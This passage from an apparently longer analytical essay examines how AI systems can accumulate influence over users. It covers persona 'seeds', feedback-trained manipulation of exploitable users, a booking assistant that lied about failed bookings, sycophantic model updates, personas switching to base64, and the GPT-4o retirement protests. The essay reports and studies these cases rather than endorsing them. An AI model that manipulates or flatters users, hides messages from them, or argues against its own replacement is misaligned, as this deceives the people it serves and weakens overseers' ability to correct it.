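### Users who carry the history themselves

Users can also supply what the assistant has forgotten. The manager might keep a page of instructions and favourite phrases, many of them written by the assistant, and paste it into each new session. The page works like the notes a memory feature keeps, except that she chooses what goes into it. She will probably keep the replies she liked and leave out those that annoyed her, so the page may lean in one direction even if the assistant did not.

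*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes an extreme version of this. In the spring of 2025, some Reddit users reported having "awakened" a persona, meaning a consistent character, in ChatGPT. Many of these personas wrote about spirals and their own self-awareness. Users shared short prompts, called seeds, that could produce similar personas in other people's chats. They also made spores, files that describe one particular persona so it can continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5, and about half worked.

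This process can push in one direction without anyone choosing that direction. A persona whose writing moves people to copy it will spread, while most others end with the chat. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit user who joked that people were serving as "copy and paste bots".

A commenter objected that Lopez says too little about why people copy the text. The commenter argued that if people believe a sentient being needs help, they are acting from misguided kindness, and calling the persona a parasite explains little. Lopez replied that a relationship can harm people whatever their motives. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the discussion had been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

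The evidence is anecdotal. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, without sampling them systematically. CivAI reports that in about 30% of cases personas began to lead projects, such as spreading seeds or campaigning for AI rights, but Lopez calls such projects "a very consistent development".

ChatGPT also had a memory feature at the time, so the original cases did not involve a system with no memory. Lopez found that cases rose sharply at the start of April 2025, before the 10 April update let ChatGPT draw on past chats. So the update probably didn't start the trend, although users said it contributed. Cases where users moved to other companies' models are better evidence that users can carry a persona themselves, because those models presumably had no notes about the persona until users pasted them in.

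Some users have also tried to preserve a model's policy. In February 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were setting up their own versions of GPT-4o, days before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT despite a campaign to keep it. They used OpenAI's service for developers, with the original GPT-4o as a source of training. This evidence is anecdotal too, since the article doesn't count these users or test how closely their versions resembled the original.

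### Training as a slow memory

A provider can also preserve traces of past sessions in the weights of its next model. Users rate replies or come back the next day, and the provider collects these signals from many people. Training then makes the kinds of reply that led to good ratings or return visits more likely, and everyone gets the new model. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so this form of memory can change every few months.

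Training of this kind can favour replies that change users as well as replies that suit them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict. Some readers may leave, and those who stay may grow more interested in whatever they see most. Such shifts can also be good, as when a collision warning helps drivers avoid crashes.

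A system that learns only from immediate results seems to have no incentive to change its users for a later benefit. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Points for defecting now | Points for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's score but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary training almost always produced this result.

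The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 points a round, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so the outer layer favoured cooperation even though each learner still counted only the current round.

Cooperation can also appear without an outer layer. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets the payoffs for defecting twice in a row (−0.5) or cooperating twice in a row (0). Even a learner that ignores the future can then rate cooperating as highly as defecting. With one standard algorithm, the learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

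An assistant with a fixed policy may be in a similar position. By the time the manager rates a reply, she has had months of sessions with the same model, so her rating partly reflects how those sessions changed her. A provider that used only ratings of single replies could therefore still favour models that make people easier to please. But the experiments involved no language models or real people, so they show only that the mechanism is possible.

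Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each faced situations others had created. This largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well in a simulated news service. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be a test that gives each user a randomly chosen model in every session, instead of the same one throughout.

### When preferences change during training

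Carroll and others describe a more general version of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Standard reinforcement learning uses one function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), to score the move from situation *s* to situation *s*′ after action *a*. Carroll and others replace it with a family of functions *R*<sub>φ</sub>, where φ stands for a person's current preferences, which the AI's actions can change.

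The same event can score well under one set of preferences φ and badly under another. Suppose the manager first wants to understand her contracts and later wants only a finished letter. A ready-made letter scores low by her first preferences and high by her second. If training adds up her ratings as she gives them, the assistant can therefore score higher by changing what she wants. Carroll and others show that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence of this kind.

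An earlier simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) showed a large difference. One recommender scored 7.5 by the preferences simulated users had under its influence, but −0.1 by the preferences they started with. Another version, trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, scored 5.3 and 6.2 on the same two measures, so a company that measured only current satisfaction would have chosen the first.

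Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same problem in language models. They trained a small Llama 3 model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, such as drug use, and gave good ratings when they got it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change with training.

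The model identified these users from background information in the opening text that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect remained when the researchers stopped describing them as gullible. A system with no memory would have such cues only if users revealed them in their messages, whereas one that stores notes could have them in every conversation.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes made the manipulation subtler. A booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned instead to discourage users from booking. The study simulated its users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies.

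### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 showed part of this process in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users who tried it before release had liked it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

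Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The version OpenAI chose had done best in tests because users came back to it more often. Selecting a model this way resembles Krueger's outer layer, because it compares whole policies by what users do over several days.

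OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when flattery pleases users at first but disappoints them later. It could also make the underlying problem worse, because measuring satisfaction over a longer period gives a model more credit for changing its users' preferences.

Later research suggests that most sycophancy arises before models are trained on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues tested their three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The researchers attribute more of the sycophancy to the text and example replies that developers choose for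 earlier stages. But OpenAI says that some of its example replies come from existing models, so feedback on an old model could still influence a new one.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found only a weak preference for agreement in three public collections of human ratings. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, a site where ordinary users vote on replies, the gap was 23 points for moral and personal claims that were wrong. People may reward flattery most when they ask about their own conduct.

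Neither study trained a model on live ratings or return rates, so they don't rule out the effect OpenAI described. But they do suggest that removing user feedback from training would leave most of the tilt.

### What a forgetful system cannot do

A system with no memory can't track one person's progress. Suppose someone wanted the manager to accept arbitration in all her contracts, so that a private arbitrator would settle disputes instead of a court. A human adviser could persuade her to accept it for small contracts in March and raise the larger ones in June. The assistant has no record of her agreement, so in June it might repeat the argument for small contracts. It can move on to larger ones only if her message shows that she has already accepted arbitration for the small ones. A memory feature would add this record.

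A system with no memory also can't choose the best week to make a request. It can respond to a goodbye or a sign of stress in the current session, but it can't wait until a contract is due for renewal or compare the user's mood today with her mood last month. With memory it could do both, but it would also need a way to send messages to contact her at the chosen time.

An assistant with no memory also can't learn which approach failed with a particular user. If she ignores a recommendation on Monday, the assistant may make it in the same way on Tuesday. Training on feedback can identify approaches that work on average, but it can't reveal that a particular manager dislikes urgency and responds to examples. With stored notes, the system could record those preferences and adjust its approach after each failure.

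A hidden plan that develops across sessions needs somewhere to store its current state. A fixed policy can contain a standing rule, such as always recommending one supplier, but anyone can test for it in fresh sessions, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes. The rule is harder to find if it applies only to messages that contain rare cues, as in the simulation where 2% of users were exploitable.

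Notes that users carry could also hide a plan. Lopez describes two personas that switched to base64, which encodes text as strings of letters, digits and symbols. Their users presumably no longer understood the messages, though Lopez decoded them. This is one anecdote, and the messages don't show that the personas had a working plan.

A memory feature would give a system a more reliable place to store such a plan. Current products let users read at least some of the stored notes, which makes a plan harder to hide. But this protects the manager only if she reads the notes and can recognise a plan in what looks like an ordinary list of preferences.

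## Who can make use of the trust and attachment that build up

A user's trust or attachment becomes influence only when it changes a decision in someone's favour. The contracts manager could be fond of her assistant for years without anyone gaining from it. But if her firm considered switching to a cheaper rival and she argued against it because she would miss the assistant, the provider could earn another year's fees.

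Such effects are hard to see while a product stays the same, because people who return out of attachment look just like people who return because the product is good. They are easier to see when a company changes or withdraws the product and users have to accept the change, leave or try to reverse it.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, according to Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

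OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Both dependence and attachment therefore seem to have contributed to the reversal.

GPT-4o came back to users on slightly different terms. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so people who had campaigned for GPT-4o's warmth could lose it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

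On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Supporters circulated petitions, and Wu found more posts under the hashtag around the retirement than at any other time, including the previous August, but OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The first protest had kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months.

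Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users would be 190,000 people, since *The Rise of Parasitic AI* put the total at 190 million in 2025. The 0.1% share also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it, because only paying users had access.

The larger protest had less effect than the smaller one, so the number of posts is a poor measure of influence. By February most use had moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI probably had fewer customers to lose.

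Some supporters are still campaigning for GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that in October one of them asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. This would let people run the original instead of the home-made versions that Quiroz-Gutierrez described. OpenAI still offers GPT-4o to developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this will end in January 2027.

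### Who posted under the hashtag

Lai collected 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by grieving for it as a friend, 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. Fewer than half of the posts fitted any of Lai's categories. Of those that did, about two thirds expressed attachment.

Many people also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make a claim about users' rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that the forced switch turned private complaints into a collective protest. If so, a provider could avoid some of the protest by keeping an old model available for a while, even if its users remained just as attached.

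Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. In posts that made a specific demand, users asked OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions slightly more often (46%) than they asked for access to GPT-4o (42%). A post could fall into more than one category.

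These percentages are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to classify the posts. So far Wu has checked only the classification of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and agreement between coders was moderate to good for the main categories.

A bigger problem is that both studies looked only at people who used a campaign's hashtag. The posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, and the accounts Wu studied averaged about ten posts each. People who didn't mind losing GPT-4o had little reason to use the hashtag. This also affects Wu's finding that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives, since someone who had found a good alternative would probably have stopped posting. Lai adds that people may exaggerate their grief or anger in public. We can therefore learn from these studies why campaigners wanted to keep GPT-4o, but not how many of its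 users were attached to it.

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) searched for the model's name instead of the hashtag and analysed 150 posts from 8 and 9 August. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people express loss. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is another reason not to treat Lai's 27% as typical of GPT-4o's users.

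### Whether it is dangerous for users to defend a model

Some researchers see the campaign to keep GPT-4o as a safety concern. As VentureBeat summarises their argument, training on human feedback made the model soothing and attentive, so people used it more and became more likely to campaign for it. From the outside, the model seemed to be "defending itself" through its users. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez warns that future models will know the tactic works.

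Naito makes a version of this argument that holds whatever goals the model has. If users are attached to a model, it becomes politically and commercially harder to change it, even for safety reasons. A provider may therefore keep a flawed model running longer than it should.

GPT-4o had flaws that could matter to vulnerable users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on the same scripted conversations with people in distress, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.41 for recognising a crisis, and the newer GPT-5-mini averaged 9.20. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini did worse at avoiding unsafe advice, averaging 9.28 compared with GPT-4o's 9.70. One of the researchers founded the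 company that makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet validated its scores against human experts.

Users may instead have been defending a service they valued, as customers often do. One person in Lai's sample described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a serious blow. People also campaign to keep features that nobody suspects of trying to preserve themselves. OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode on 11 December 2026, and the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) argues for keeping it because customers depend on it for work, education and accessibility.

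This explains the protest without assuming that the model tried to preserve itself, but the safety concern remains. Users can value a service for good reasons and still make it harder for the provider to fix a fault that those users haven't noticed.

To show that GPT-4o took an active part, researchers would need evidence that its replies encouraged people to campaign. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a closely related behaviour for testing, in which a model argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system by raising practical-sounding objections, such as users' dependence on it. Lopez describes personas that campaigned for AI rights with their users, but these were unusual cases. The posts that Lai and Wu collected are evidence of what users wanted, but not of whether GPT-4o's replies had encouraged them.

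OpenAI also kept more control than Naito's argument might suggest. Users' attachment delayed GPT-4o's retirement but didn't prevent it. While the model was still available, OpenAI redirected sensitive conversations to other models, although about a fifth of the posts that made demands in Wu's study opposed such interventions.

### Replika and Soulmate

Replika, a dedicated companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023. The app kept running, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". Lai cites a case study by Ciriello and others in which users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company.

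These users had been very attached to their companions. Keeman and Keeman describe a study by De Freitas and others in which Replika users were more satisfied with their companion than with most of their human relationships, and about 37% called it a partner. Their attachment didn't make them accept the company's decision, and it seems to have made them angrier. So a provider can't count on users' affection for a companion to make them loyal to the provider.

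Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely a few months later, and some users held digital funerals. Lai summarises a study by Banks, who found that how people coped depended on what they thought their companion was. Those who thought it could exist elsewhere tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was inseparable from the app grieved for it as a permanent death.

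GPT-4o's campaigners mostly resembled the second group. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that people who saw their companion this way had no reason to move to another provider, so they could only pressure OpenAI. Few posts mentioned alternatives, which fits this argument, although the choice of hashtag could also explain it.

### Selling an app whose users come back

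Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for its app, brand and AI models, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the court approves the sale, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the new owner. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale at the end of the month.

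The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal covers 21 million accounts, or about $1.20 in cash for each. The buyer is also getting the brand and the models, and many of the accounts may be inactive, so this figure isn't the price of a returning user. The opening bid was $10 million, so the auction more than doubled the price.

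Forty-two state attorneys general have tried to block the sale over concerns about children's privacy, Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Character.AI replies that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the app.

But by running the app, the new owner gets users who already return to characters they like, which a copy of the data would not provide. It gets them although it did nothing to earn their trust. Most of the Character.AI users Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice were still using it a year later. Character.AI keeps chat histories, so it isn't a forgetful system, and some users might leave if those disappeared. But the habit of returning and the fondness for a character belong to the user, so a new owner could benefit from them even if it deleted every old chat.

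Replika's experience suggests how a new owner could use this attachment. Users are likely to object if their character's personality changes, but they may put up with a higher price, and they may not notice if the character starts to recommend a particular product. There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to do any of this, and the company said in its announcement that it is committed to high safety and privacy standards.

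### Who benefits

GPT-4o arguably benefited from its users' attachment, because it stayed in ChatGPT for six more months. It also affected its successors, since OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It is reasonable to call this "AI influence" to the extent that GPT-4o's way of replying made people attached enough to defend it. The name would fit better if its replies had urged them to campaign, and less well if most of them mainly wanted to choose their own tools.

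OpenAI could also benefit from this attachment, because it restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Many of the protesters were already subscribers, so the decision may have prevented cancellations more than it attracted new customers. Calling this AI influence without mentioning OpenAI would be misleading, because the company decided what to charge for and received the money.

A company that bought Character.AI would benefit from attachment that users formed under the previous owner. If it only raised the price, it would be putting ordinary commercial pressure on people who didn't want to lose a companion. If it instructed the characters to recommend a product, the AI would be persuading users on the owner's behalf. "Influence through AI" would be a more accurate term in that case because it leaves open who gave the instruction.

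Sometimes nobody benefits from a user's trust or attachment. When Soulmate closed, the users who saw their companion as inseparable from the app lost something they cared about, but their grief didn't bring the app back or give a rival new customers. Nobody would benefit either if the manager lost her skill at writing letters and the assistant then went offline for a week. These harms may be serious, but they aren't influence, because no decision has changed in anyone's favour.

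Another companion app may still find it easier to recruit a user who is grieving such a loss, and the Soulmate users who rebuilt their companions on other services did bring those services some business. Whether a user's weakness gives anyone influence over them can therefore depend on who is there to take advantage of it.

### Why attachment may stay behind while trust moves on

Attachment to GPT-4o did not automatically transfer to GPT-5, although people could use the same app and account. One user in Lai's sample said using a new model was like meeting a new person. Many users complained that the newer models were colder, but Keeman and Keeman found no significant difference in empathy. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83.

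The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent and so produced more of the outstanding moments that people remember. Their data give this only limited support. The empathy scores of a third model, o4-mini, varied even more than GPT-4o's, but it inspired no comparable campaign. The researchers respond that few ordinary ChatGPT users talked to o4-mini.

A simpler explanation is that users had got used to GPT-4o in particular. Over many months, a user learns a model's jokes and turns of phrase, and how to word a question to get a good answer. People in Lai's sample who used GPT-4o for work had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building routines around them. Much of this is useless with a new model, even one whose replies are just as kind. Keeman and Keeman's test could not detect this loss, because the messages came from a script and no user had a history with either model.

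Trust in assistants as a category should transfer more easily, because it is an expectation about what this kind of product can do. If the manager expects assistants to read contracts correctly, that expectation doesn't depend on one model's style. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2 by January 2026, which fits this explanation, but the same would happen if people simply accepted ChatGPT's default.

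Trust that passes from one model to the next can be misplaced. In a scripted conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. Each score comes from only five runs, but if the difference is real, someone who had learned from GPT-4o that ChatGPT refers risky medical questions to a doctor might wrongly assume that any advice GPT-5-mini gave was safe.

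General trust helps a provider because it survives a change of model with little protest from users, but it also makes it easier for them to try a rival's assistant. Attachment is better at keeping users, as long as the provider doesn't change the companion.

### The quieter route at work

Dependence at work causes less public protest, partly because business customers have other ways to deal with a change. OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice before it withdrew one version of GPT-4o from its developer service, according to VentureBeat. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got about two weeks' notice before its final retirement. OpenAI also lets workplaces turn on some older models for a limited time if their work relies on them, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A manager who needs the old model for another month can ask an administrator to change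 a setting instead of complaining on social media.

Some businesses may not know which model they depend on. Digital Matters warns that the AI features on a company's website may run on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI also plans to withdraw from developers in January. The company might find out only when something stops working.

At work, trust and dependence are also more likely to change what people let an assistant do. Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than beginners do. The contracts manager might begin by checking every letter her assistant drafts, then let it send routine letters itself, and later let it accept small quotes from suppliers. Each step could be sensible if the assistant had done well up to then.

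A permission stays in force until someone withdraws it, even if the provider has since replaced the model the manager had judged trustworthy. Unlike the other carry-overs, it lets the assistant act without the manager feeling or deciding anything at the time. The assistant could accept a quote while she is on holiday.

Suppose the assistant handles 200 small orders a year, worth £2,000 each on average. If it slightly favours one supplier and this shifts 5% of the orders to them, the supplier gains £20,000 a year in sales. The supplier need not have arranged this or even know about it. The manager's opinion of the supplier doesn't have to change either, whereas GPT-4o's users had to care enough to protest before their attachment could affect OpenAI's decision.

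"AI influence" is a better description here than in the GPT-4o case, because the assistant's output settles the decision directly. This influence is also harder for researchers to find, because people who have delegated small purchases don't usually post about it, so a study of hashtags will miss them. The firm could look for the influence in its own records by listing what the assistant has permission to do and comparing the orders it placed with those that staff would have placed.
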